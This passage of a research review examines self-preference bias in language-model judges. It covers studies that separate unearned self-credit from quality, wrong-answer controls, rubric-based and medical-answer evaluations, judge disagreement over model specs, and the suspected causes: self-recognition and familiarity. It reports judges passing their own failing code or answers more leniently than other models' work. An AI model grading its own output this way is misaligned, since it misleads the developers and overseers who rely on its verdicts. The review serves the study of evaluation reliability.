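All three annotators agreed 81 percent of the time. Agreement corrected for chance was low, averaging 0.28, though Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that such measures have known problems when scores are very unevenly distributed. Any remaining noise in the human scores matters because a regression gives too little weight to a noisy score, so part of a model's real advantage in quality can look like bias. The researchers acknowledge that variability in the human ratings could inflate their estimates. The overall pattern held when they used scores from models outside the family in question as the reference.

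### Separating unearned credit from unrecognised merit

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reran four earlier designs, including those of both Chen teams. They argue that reference labels are not enough, because the labels show that the judge was wrong but not that self-preference caused the error.

They begin by splitting the net bias into two parts. Let Acc be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is the better one. Let LSP (legitimate self-preference) be the average probability that the judge gives to its own answer in those cases, and ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) the average probability it gives to its own answer when that answer is worse. The judge's total vote for itself is Acc·LSP + (1 − Acc)·ILSP. Subtracting Acc, the share it deserves, gives

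Bias = (1 − Acc)·ILSP − Acc·(1 − LSP)

The first term is unearned credit and the second is unrecognised merit. Suppose a model's answers are better 60 percent of the time (Acc = 0.6), and it gives its own answer a probability of 0.9 when it is better and 0.4 when it is worse. Its unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and its unrecognised merit is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The net bias is 0.10, so the model gives its own answers an average probability of 0.7 instead of 0.6.

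The formula also shows a weakness in any net measure: a judge can appear biased even when its choices don't depend on who wrote the answers. If a judge can't tell good answers from bad ones and picks at random, LSP and ILSP are both 0.5, and the measured bias is 0.5 − Acc. The judge then appears to favour itself by 40 points if its own answers deserve to win 10 percent of the time, and to mark itself down by 10 points if they deserve to win 60 percent of the time.

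This probably explains the 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen. In Roytburg and colleagues' rerun on the same data, that model gave its own worse answers an average probability of 49.8 percent, almost exactly the 50 percent expected by chance.

### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

ILSP alone doesn't solve this, since a judge that tosses a coin still picks its own worse answer half the time. Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control group. Suppose the question is 17 × 24, and the judge answered 398 while its opponent answered 408, which is correct. When it compares the two, the judge gives its own 398 a probability of 40 percent. The researchers then find a third model that also got the question wrong, say with 418, and ask the same judge to compare 418 with 408. If the judge gives 418 a probability of 35 percent, only 5 of the 40 points can come from the answer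 being its own.

The measure is the average of this difference over all the questions where the judge's answer lost:

excess = P(picks own worse answer) − P(picks another model's worse answer)

When several other models also failed the question, the researchers average over those models. On open-ended tasks, "worse" means that a panel of models preferred the opponent's answer. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, the researchers report that the control accounts for 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference, which leaves 10.4 percent.

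That headline figure matches the plain average of the percentage drops in 50 of the 54 rows of the paper's main table, where each row is one judge on one dataset. (The other four rows cover news summaries.) Over those 50 rows, judges gave their own worse answers an average probability of about 39 percent, which was about 5 points above the control. The 5-point excess is more informative than the percentage drop, because a fair but fallible judge also picks the worse answer sometimes. The 39 percent was therefore never all self-preference, and a large share of it should disappear under any sound control.

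The average also hides a wide spread. In the table, 28 of the 54 rows still show a statistically significant excess, while 21 show none or a negative one. These rows include some of the largest effects and the clearest reversals:

| Judge | Task | Probability given to its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
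| Gemma-2-9B | Everyday instructions (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics (MATH500) | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Mathematics (MATH500) | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The 23.3-point excess in the top row is doubtful. A second table breaks down the same judge's results by opponent and gives excesses from −2.2 to +24.5 points, with an unweighted average of about 12. Any ordinary weighting of those seven figures is unlikely to produce 23.3. The same breakdown for Qwen2.5-72B averages about 20, close to its reported 19.3, so Qwen's result on the exam questions is more reliable. Qwen's mathematics result rests on only 20 incorrect examples.

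### How good is the control?

The control assumes that two wrong answers to a question are equally convincing apart from who wrote them, which may not be true. A judge that calculates 17 × 24 as 398 will find 398 more convincing than 418 because it makes the same error, not because of self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues tested for this by keeping only the cases where the other model had given the same wrong final answer as the judge. Averaged over the three tasks with an answer key, Llama-3.3-70B still favoured its own version by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9. The other eight judges had an excess of zero or below. For those three models, agreement with the final answer can't explain the whole effect, so the reasoning or the wording must matter too. The judge may still be favouring a mistaken step because it finds it plausible, rather than favouring the text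 because it is its own.

The replacement answer can also be better or worse than the one it replaces, which is a particular worry for the news summaries. The stand-ins for GPT-4 included two newer models, DeepSeek-V3 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. GPT-4 may have voted for their losing summaries more often than its own because theirs were better. The matching seems sound on average, since judges and their stand-ins had similar win rates (a correlation of 0.85), but similar overall win rates don't guarantee that the two answers to any one question are equally good.

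The control also covers only the comparisons that the judge's answer should have lost, so it misses self-preference when two answers are equally good and the judge keeps choosing its own. Such ties could be common under a constitution, where two replies may comply equally well and differ only in tone.

Applying the control changes one earlier result about how to reduce the bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers much less often if they reasoned in writing first. For Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics, the rate fell from 57 to 19 percent. Roytburg and colleagues call the benefit inconsistent. In their tables, reasoning lowered the excess on the exam questions for all five judges they tested, from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama-3.3-70B. In mathematics, the excess rose for two Qwen models, from 9.4 to 18.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter version. Reasoning may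 help a judge find the right answer and still leave it more likely to favour its own wrong answers than those of other models.

### Eight current models judging medical answers

The models in these studies are mostly from 2024 or earlier. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, September 2026) tested much newer ones. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. The answers were shown in random order, without the names of the models that wrote them.

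Their main measure compares two ranks for the same answer:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions closer to first place than the other judges did. All eight models showed the effect, from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's win rate implies that it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other seven judges ranked them at about 4.7.

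The study also shows that raw win rates can be misleading. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above 99.4 percent of its competitors, but the other judges also put its answers near the top. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked itself above only 30.2 percent of its competitors, yet it placed its answers 0.73 positions higher than the other judges did. Scores can mislead too. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but still ranked itself above 93.7 percent of its competitors. Its low scores probably reflect strict grading overall rather than a tendency to underrate its own answers.

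The effect was smaller in simulated patient consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. It was about the same size when the judges ranked answers without written criteria, and slightly smaller when they were told who wrote each answer.

### Does the medical study meet Roytburg's objection?

The design partly separates bias from quality. Every judge ranks the same answer, so a model doesn't count as biased just because it writes good answers. The design also gives some protection against mistaking random errors for bias. A judge that ranked at random would give its own answers an average rank of 4.5. Weak models would then appear to favour themselves, because other judges rank them near the bottom, and strong models would appear self-critical. Random errors alone can't explain why the two Qwen models, whose answers ranked lowest, were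 among the less biased, while the top-ranked Claude Opus 5 still favoured itself.

Ansari and colleagues compared different judges' rankings of the same answer, which doesn't rule out blind spots that a model has both as writer and as judge. A model that has learned an outdated drug dose will write it and rank it highly, while judges that have learned the current dose mark the answer down. The model would then show a large Answer Rank Bias even if authorship had no effect on its ranking. Testing for this requires giving the same judge another model's answer with the same fault, as Roytburg and colleagues did.

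The study also had no outside standard for which judge was right, because its blinded review by physicians was still incomplete. In some cases, a model may have been right to rank its own answer higher than the other judges did.

The figures for model families offer a clue. Judges from the same family ranked the family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answers, so it can't show whether siblings favour each other. Combined with the first result, however, it gives a rough estimate. Let x be a model's preference for its own answer and y its sibling's preference for that answer, both measured against the six judges from other families. If the two averages weight all models equally, then

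(x + y) / 2 = 1.27 and x − y/7 = 1.22

which gives x ≈ 1.4 and y ≈ 1.2. So a sibling that had no part in writing the answer favours it almost as much as the author does. Most of the effect would then come from something that models in a family share, such as style, knowledge or a view of what makes a good answer.

Whether to call this self-preference depends on the reader's question. Someone choosing a medical model from a ranking needs to know that the order changes with the judge, and the study shows this well. It provides much less evidence on whether a judge favours an answer because the judge wrote it.

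### Does the bias grow with size?

One Chen team found that larger models were less biased, and the other found that larger models favoured their own mistakes more. These findings appear to conflict, but Roytburg and colleagues' rerun of the AlpacaEval comparisons shows how both can be right. In the table, Qwen2.5 models of different sizes judge their own answers against those of the same opponent, Llama-3.1-70B, in cases where the panel preferred the opponent's answer. The third column can be calculated from the other two.

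| Parameters of the Qwen2.5 judge | Probability given to its own worse answer | Probability given to another model's worse answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | 32.5% | +3.3 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 points |

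Larger judges are less likely to prefer the worse of two answers, whether it is their own or another model's, so their overall bias falls. But they improve faster at rejecting other models' worse answers than at rejecting their own. The smallest judge is no more likely to prefer a worse answer when it wrote that answer, because it can hardly tell which answer is better. The largest judge is about twice as likely to do so.

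According to Chen, Wang and colleagues, the panel preferred the 32-billion-parameter model's answers to the Llama model's 60.2 percent of the time, so the model should lose about 40 of every 100 comparisons. An excess of 11.9 points in those 40 shifts about 5 verdicts in its favour, which is enough to reverse a close contest but not to hide a large difference in quality.

The excess also grows with model size on the exam questions, rising steadily from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen to 19.3 for the 72-billion-parameter version. The pattern is weaker in mathematics, where the Qwen figures rise unevenly and no Llama model shows a positive excess.

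Size can't be the only factor. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have the same number of parameters, but their excess on the exam questions is 7.3 and 23.3 points respectively in Roytburg and colleagues' main table. (The breakdown by opponent gives lower averages for both, but a similar difference.) Their training must account for some of this difference. The questions that larger models get wrong also tend to be harder, so comparing models of different sizes partly means comparing results on different questions.

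In the medical study, the more capable model showed the larger bias in three of the four model families, all but Google's. The measure may understate the bias of the best models, because their answers already rank near the top. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 on average, so its bias of 0.97 positions was close to the maximum possible, about one position.

The best evidence on current models comes from a study that lacks the wrong-answer control, and the studies with that control tested older models. If the trend in the Qwen2.5 models has continued, a strong judge in 2026 would seldom misjudge its own answers, but when it did, it would be considerably more lenient than it is towards work of the same quality from another model.

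## Do explicit principles keep a judge from favouring itself?

A judge that only has to pick the better of two answers can use any criteria. A constitution limits those criteria by making the judge say whether an answer breaks a particular rule, which might leave less room for favouritism. But the judge still has to decide what the rule requires and whether the answer meets that requirement, and precise wording can settle only the first of these.

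In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, models favoured their own answers by about the same amount with written criteria as without, which gives some reason to doubt that explicit principles prevent self-preference. However, those judges ranked eight answers against each other, while a constitutional judge often checks one answer against a list of principles.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studies this second format and is the closest experiment to grading against principles. It uses 12 models as both generators and judges: three sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, two Llama 4 models (Scout and Maverick), GPT-5 and its open-weight relative GPT-oss-120B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. In the main experiments, a judge received one answer and one criterion and classified the answer as meeting the criterion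 or not.

The criteria came from three benchmarks:

- IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas".
- LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The researchers used 177 of them and turned each of 5,685 hidden tests into a criterion, so the judge had to say whether a program would pass that test.
- HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by people. Some concern accuracy, while others concern subjective matters such as tone.

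Their measure looks only at failures, meaning criteria that an answer does not meet according to the reference label:

ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A judge that is equally lenient towards all models has a ratio of 1. The denominator leaves out models from the judge's own family, since a judge may favour those too.

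### Results on the three benchmarks

The table gives the ratio for eight of the judges, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 (1.00–1.06) | 1.54 (1.38–1.73) | 1.16 (1.14–1.17) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 (0.91–1.20) | 1.17 (1.14–1.20) | 0.80 (0.79–0.82) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
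| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 (0.88–1.44) | 1.71 (1.57–1.85) | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |

On IFEval most ratios are close to 1, and only two of the 12 judges (Qwen 3 235B and the largest Gemma) show a clear excess. This is partly a ceiling effect. Gemma 3 4B passed 96 percent of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own. The eight Gemma, Llama and Qwen judges each passed between 71 and 99 percent of their own failures. For these judges leniency is a much bigger problem than self-preference, even with rules as simple as a ban on commas. GPT-5 was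 far stricter, but it had only 32 failures of its own to judge, so its interval is very wide.

More reasoning did not reduce Claude Sonnet 4.5's self-preference. When it went from its default setting to low reasoning effort, the share of IFEval criteria it judged correctly rose from 84 to 92 percent, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.56. The intervals overlap a little, so the increase in the ratio may be partly noise.

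### What a ratio of 20 means

GPT-5 judged 97 percent of the LiveCodeBench criteria correctly. The counts behind the ratios explain why its result there seems inconsistent with that accuracy.

| Judge on LiveCodeBench | Own failures it passed | Unrelated models' failures it passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% (128 of 337) | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% (115 of 578) | 3.3% | 5.97 |
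| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% (253 of 853) | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% (396 of 1,042) | 22.3% | 1.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% (1,629 of 2,095) | 57.9% | 1.34 |

GPT-5 passed only 1.9 percent of unrelated models' failures, and those failures vastly outnumber its own, so its overall accuracy was high. Its ratio is large because this small error rate is the denominator. If GPT-5 had halved that rate to 0.95 percent, its ratio would have doubled to 40, even if it had judged its own work the same way. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed exactly the same share of its own failures as GPT-5, but its ratio is only 1.71 because it was also lenient towards other models.

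Still, a developer who relied on GPT-5 to find the faults in code that GPT-5 wrote would miss 38 percent of the failed tests.

The effect on a benchmark score also depends on how often a model fails. GPT-5's programs pass about 94 percent of the tests, so 128 false passes add roughly 2 points to its score. Unrelated models gain about 0.4 points each on average from GPT-5's mistakes. Llama 4 Maverick, whose ratio is only 1.34, adds about 28 points to its own score and about 12 to an unrelated model's, partly because it fails many more tests than most of them. These figures ignore tests that a judge wrongly marks as failed, which would lower the scores. A high ratio is therefore a warning about how a judge treats its own errors, but a poor measure of how far the final ranking is off.

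The intervals for LiveCodeBench are probably also too narrow, because Pombal and colleagues computed them by resampling individual verdicts as if each were independent. Each problem has about 32 tests, so GPT-5's 337 failures may come from only a few dozen programs. A judge that wrongly treats a program as correct will tend to pass it on every test.

### Favouritism or a repeated mistake?

Whether a program passes a hidden test isn't open to interpretation, so GPT-5 wasn't exploiting a vague rule. It had to work out what a program would do, and it was much worse at this when the program was its own. One possible explanation is that it made the same mistake when writing the program and when judging it, such as misreading the problem.

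The results for model families fit this explanation. GPT-5 passed about 22 percent of GPT-oss-120B's failures, 11.9 times the rate for unrelated models. GPT-oss-120B passed about 30 percent of GPT-5's failures but only 20 percent of its own, which would be odd if its verdicts depended on who wrote the program. More likely, the two models make similar mistakes, or GPT-5's mistakes are harder to spot.

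Difficulty alone doesn't explain the result, because on tests that GPT-5 and a model of similar ability had both failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own program as the other model's. However, the two programs may have had different bugs, whereas Roytburg and colleagues compared outputs with the same error. This result therefore can't rule out that GPT-5 repeated its original mistake when judging.

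If the judge has to work something out, a clearer criterion won't make GPT-5 a reliable judge of its own outputs.

Pombal and colleagues also had judges use the same IFEval criteria to either compare two answers or give one answer an overall mark, leaving out GPT-5 and the Claude models to save money. Self-preference was significantly worse in comparisons, but about the same for overall marks as for separate criteria. So the advantage of a rubric over a comparison seems to come from judging answers one at a time, and splitting the verdict into yes-or-no questions adds little protection. Showing the judge one criterion at a time even produced slightly more self-preference than showing it the whole list.

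### Medical answers and the points at stake

HealthBench is closer to a constitution because many of its criteria call for judgement. No program can supply the reference labels, so the researchers used a majority vote of five models. They chose the largest model from each family, except that they used GPT-oss-120B instead of GPT-5. A judge's "error" on this benchmark is therefore a disagreement with other models, and nobody has shown that people would agree with the majority.

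Six of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1, and four had ratios clearly below. Llama 4 Maverick passed 17 percent of its own failures but 24 percent of those by unrelated models. Its ratio hardly changed when the researchers removed it from the panel, so Maverick's own votes on the panel don't explain the low figure. The panel mattered more for GPT-oss-120B, whose ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 when the researchers excluded its family from the vote.

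To estimate how much this could affect a leaderboard, the researchers compared each judge's scores with the panel's, then subtracted the judge's average difference to remove general leniency. If a judge scores models 5 points above the panel on average but itself 9 points above, its bonus for itself is 4 points.

On this measure, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100 (interval 4.1 to 5.2), and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 (10.3 to 11.6). GPT-5 leads the second-placed model by 8 points in the panel's scores, so its bonus wouldn't change which model ranks first. Four lower-ranked models are within 4 points of each other, so a bonus of this size could easily change their order.

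Pombal and colleagues describe a clear pattern of judges overrating themselves, but the pattern depends heavily on these two models. Four of the other ten rated themselves significantly lower than the panel did, and the average difference between self-ratings and panel ratings across those ten is close to zero.

Even the two large bonuses may not be entirely self-preference. Six other judges also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 3 to 5 points, so its answers may have flaws that weaker judges generally fail to penalise. The two Claude judges also scored GPT-5 higher than the panel did, by 1 and 2 points. If GPT-5 is a better judge of medicine than the panel, some of its 4.6-point bonus could be deserved.

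### Which criteria are most affected?

The researchers then asked which types of criteria make a judge favour itself more. They fitted a regression to about 212,000 HealthBench verdicts, controlling for each judge's leniency and each conversation's difficulty. The results are odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of a wrongly favourable verdict divided by the chance of a correct one. An odds ratio of 1 means that the type of criterion makes no difference to self-preference.

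| Type of criterion | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Communication (theme) | 6.5 | 1.1 to 38 |
| Emergency referrals (theme) | 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Global health (theme) | 2.1 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| Complex responses (theme) | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Negatively worded | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |

The figure for communication is too uncertain to show much beyond the direction of the effect. HealthBench also sorts criteria by the quality they assess, but judges were not detectably more biased on communication quality or completeness than on accuracy. So the evidence that subjective criteria increase self-preference is weaker than one might expect, and seems to depend more on the topic of the conversation than on what the criterion assesses.

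A negatively worded criterion describes a fault, such as "is overly verbose", and an answer loses points if the description fits. An overly favourable judge misses the fault. Many constitutional principles are prohibitions and work similarly, so the result suggests that a self-judge may overlook breaches of "do not" rules slightly more often. But the effect is tiny. If a judge would otherwise miss 20 percent of its own faults, an odds ratio of 1.08 raises this to about 21 percent. The researchers also warn that their intervals are slightly too narrow, and the lower end is already near 1, which would mean no effect. Describing a fault ("is overly verbose") also differs from forbidding it ("do not be verbose"). Rewriting a constitution's prohibitions as positive instructions on this evidence would be premature.

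On IFEval, self-preference fell when the researchers dropped the criteria on which the judges agreed least. Constitutional principles are much vaguer than anything in IFEval, so it is worth asking how often judges agree about them.

### Should a model at least satisfy its own developer's judge?

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *SpecEval* that, at a minimum, a model should consistently satisfy its developer's published rules when the developer's own model is the judge. They call this three-way consistency because it compares a single company's rules, its model's answers and its judge model's verdicts. If a model fails this test, its developer largely loses the objection that the judge misread the rules, which it could raise if the judge were another company's model.

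An advantage of self-judging is that a low score is hard to attribute to bias against the output, because leniency and self-preference would both tend to raise the score. For the same reason, a high score is much weaker evidence than a low one.

One study tested each statement in the companies' rulebooks with 20 prompts. When each model judged its own outputs, the compliance rate was 81.6 percent for Anthropic's model with its constitution, 75.9 percent for OpenAI's with its Model Spec, and 64 percent for Google's with its rules. Scores averaged over judges from all three companies were similar, which suggests that self-judging didn't inflate the results much.

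These figures shouldn't be used to rank the companies, because the rulebooks differ and Google's was written in 2022 for an earlier system called Sparrow. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also wrote all the prompts, and the researchers picked a set on which GPT-4.1's own answers covered the full range from good to bad. The pass rates therefore depend partly on how hard the researchers made the test.

A judge can also lower the score by reading a rule too literally. Under OpenAI's rule on preventing imminent harm, the model should offer a disclaimer and generic advice. When several models gave instructions for CPR, the judges failed them for being too specific, even though CPR may be what prevents the harm. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the judges, for following the narrow wording over the spirit of the rule, and the wording itself. So a low score from a developer's own judge shows an inconsistency, but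 the fault may lie in the answer, the verdict or the rule.

### How far do judges from different developers agree?

Judges can give similar average scores and still disagree a lot about individual answers. Researchers at Anthropic, Thinking Machines and elsewhere measured this disagreement directly in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). They generated prompts that force a choice between two values and collected answers from five OpenAI models. Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then each read the whole Model Spec and decided whether each answer complied with it.

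Claude flagged 48.1 percent of the 5,000 answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5 percent and o3 35.5 percent. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5 percent of answers, Claude and Gemini on 72.4 percent, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8 percent.

Those rates sound better than they are. Given how often the three judges flagged answers, they would have agreed about 52 percent of the time by chance. Their average agreement was 72 percent, so they covered

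(72 − 52) / (100 − 52) ≈ 0.42

of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. This is the Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 that Zhang and colleagues report and call moderate.

The choice of judge can therefore change the result substantially. On the prompts where the OpenAI models' answers differed most, all five models broke the rules in 9.7 percent of cases by majority vote of the judges, but in 49.4 percent if a flag from any one judge is enough.

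Favouring models from the same developer doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement between judges. All the answers came from OpenAI models, including o3 itself, but o3 flagged only one percentage point fewer than Gemini. The researchers read cases where the judges disagreed and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the rules. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided it. o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false. Claude failed it because leaving out well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. Claude was more permissive in another case, accepting an explanation of how banks assess loans, while o3 objected that it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice.

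The prompts were built to create conflicts, so agreement on ordinary requests should be higher. But developers most need the judge in hard cases. If a self-judge passes an answer in one of these cases and an external judge fails it, the cause may be different interpretations of the principle rather than self-preference.

### More detailed principles

A developer might try to fix this by writing the principles more precisely. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) tried this for content moderation at the technology company Cisco. They replaced paragraph-long definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with long documents that they also call constitutions. The harassment document, at more than 300 lines, lists the elements that must all be present, such as a real target and hostile intent,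 and includes worked examples and rulings on borderline cases.

With the one-paragraph definition, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 disagreed on 47 of every 1,000 real chatbot conversations about whether they contained harassing content. With the long document, they disagreed on 1.5 of every 1,000. The largest improvement was between Opus and GPT-5.4 Mini on harassing intent, where disagreement fell 57-fold. The gains were smaller for hate speech, where the short definition already worked fairly well.

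These rates are low because most real conversations are obviously harmless. Only about 9 in 1,000 involve harassment, so 1.5 disagreements per 1,000 could still be a noticeable share of the cases that matter. On a set of deliberately harmful requests, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 disagreed about criminal intent in 84 of every 1,000 cases, even with the long document. Three people reading the same document disagreed in 301 of every 1,000.

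Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of the remaining disagreements and found that most were ambiguous. The models cited real but different provisions. Telling the models how cautious to be didn't settle these cases, because each model understood the instruction differently.

The models in the study labelled conversations rather than grading their own answers, so the study didn't measure self-preference. The researchers also haven't released the documents, so outsiders can't check them. The study is still good evidence that detailed wording can remove much of the disagreement over what a rule means. Claude's current constitution favours judgement over strict rules, which by design gives up some of that benefit.

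Detailed wording can also make a judge consistently wrong. The first version of the harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures. A judge using it missed 65 percent of the harmful requests people had labelled as harassment, including many requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. A series of small amendments reduced this to 48 percent.

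## Why does a model judge its own text differently?

A judge with a precise rubric and no information about authorship can still judge its own failures more leniently than another model's. Sometimes this may be because it repeats the mistake it made when writing. Researchers have also proposed that the judge may recognise its own writing, that it may favour text it finds predictable, or that the layout of the conversation may present the text as something the judge has already said.

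The remedy depends on the cause. Changing a few words might stop a judge from recognising its own answer, but it wouldn't help with a judge that scores a draft leniently because the draft appears in its own previous turn.

### Recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested the first explanation on news summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model wrote one-sentence summaries of articles from the XSUM dataset, and three or four lines of highlights for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The researchers then showed each model an article with two summaries, its own and one by another model or a person, and asked either which it had written or which it preferred. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the probability that the model gave to its own summary. A score of 0.5 means no recognition or no preference.

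Recognition here means only that a model picks out its own text more often than it would by chance. The term doesn't imply that the model has any concept of itself.

Before any extra training, GPT-4 scored 0.67 on XSUM and 0.75 on the CNN articles for recognising its own summaries, and 0.71 and 0.91 for preferring them. People preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57 percent of the time and to Llama 2's 63 percent of the time, so GPT-4's preference for its own summaries seems stronger than their quality justified, although its scores also include comparisons with human-written summaries. The two weaker models could barely recognise their own summaries.

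To find out whether recognition causes preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, and then asked about preference on articles they hadn't trained on. GPT-3.5's scores on XSUM rose together:

| Training examples | Recognition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 |
| 2 | 0.631 | 0.618 |
| 10 | 0.674 | 0.657 |
| 500 | 0.896 | 0.898 |

None of the training examples required the model to pick the better summary. The effect also carried over to the CNN articles, where the preference score of the version trained on 500 XSUM examples rose from 0.43 to 0.75.

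Another explanation is that training taught GPT-3.5 to give the number of its own summary whatever the question was. This may have happened because the recognition and preference prompts are almost the same apart from the question, and both require the answer "1" or "2". The control runs also support this explanation. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 to pick the longer summary of a CNN article, its recognition score on those articles fell to 0.17 and its preference score to 0.19, most likely because it kept picking the longer summary in reply to both questions. Panickssery and colleagues report that the control models fall on the same line as the others, and count this as evidence for their hypothesis. But a habit of answering both questions the same way would also put them on that line.

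The results for Llama 2 don't settle whether self-recognition causes self-preference. The paper states that both models passed 90 percent accuracy at recognition after training on 500 examples, but its table gives Llama 2 a recognition score of only 0.45 on XSUM, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Before training, Llama 2 was at chance on recognition, yet its confidence that it had written a summary correlated strongly with its confidence that it preferred that summary (0.73 on a scale from −1 to 1). Recognition can't explain that correlation, because the model couldn't yet recognise its own text.

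The researchers call their evidence initial. They say that the tools needed to look inside models and prove the causal claim don't yet exist, and that they had no ground-truth check on the quality of the summaries.

Recognition was also much weaker when the model was shown only one summary, and a constitutional critic usually judges one draft at a time. When asked whether it had written a summary, GPT-4 gave an average probability of 4 percent for its own summaries and 20 percent for Llama 2's. GPT-3.5 answered yes for nearly every summary, including those written by humans. If these models were lenient toward a single draft of their own, self-recognition probably wasn't the cause. Newer models may be better at recognizing their own text.

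### Familiarity

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it, simply because the text is the kind it would write. The usual measure of this is perplexity, which describes how surprising a model finds a piece of text. For a text of N word-pieces,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of log p(each piece, given everything before it) )

Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every piece of a text a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every piece a probability of one tenth. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity because it built them from pieces it gave a high probability.

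*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) tested eight judges using 33,000 chatbot conversations in which people had compared the answers of two models. GPT-4 showed the largest bias. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5 percent of the time, but when they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5 percent of the time. In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began its answer by explaining that a language model can't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

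(Part of the gap may reflect uncertainty on hard cases. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88 percent of these comparisons, so the rest may include many close calls.)

To find the cause, the researchers calculated each answer's perplexity for each judge, where lower perplexity means more predictable text. They grouped the pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and checked how often the judge picked the more predictable one. Four of the six open models they tested favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did, and so did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models added later. For four of the six, whether the judge had written one of the answers mattered little when the difference in perplexity was the same. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference may just be a preference for familiar text.

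The main weakness of this test is that it excludes GPT-4, whose perplexity values weren't available. Of the six models tested, only Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B clearly favoured their own answers, and three underrated theirs. One of those three, oasst-pythia-12B, favoured predictable text more than people did, so favouring predictable text doesn't always lead to self-preference.

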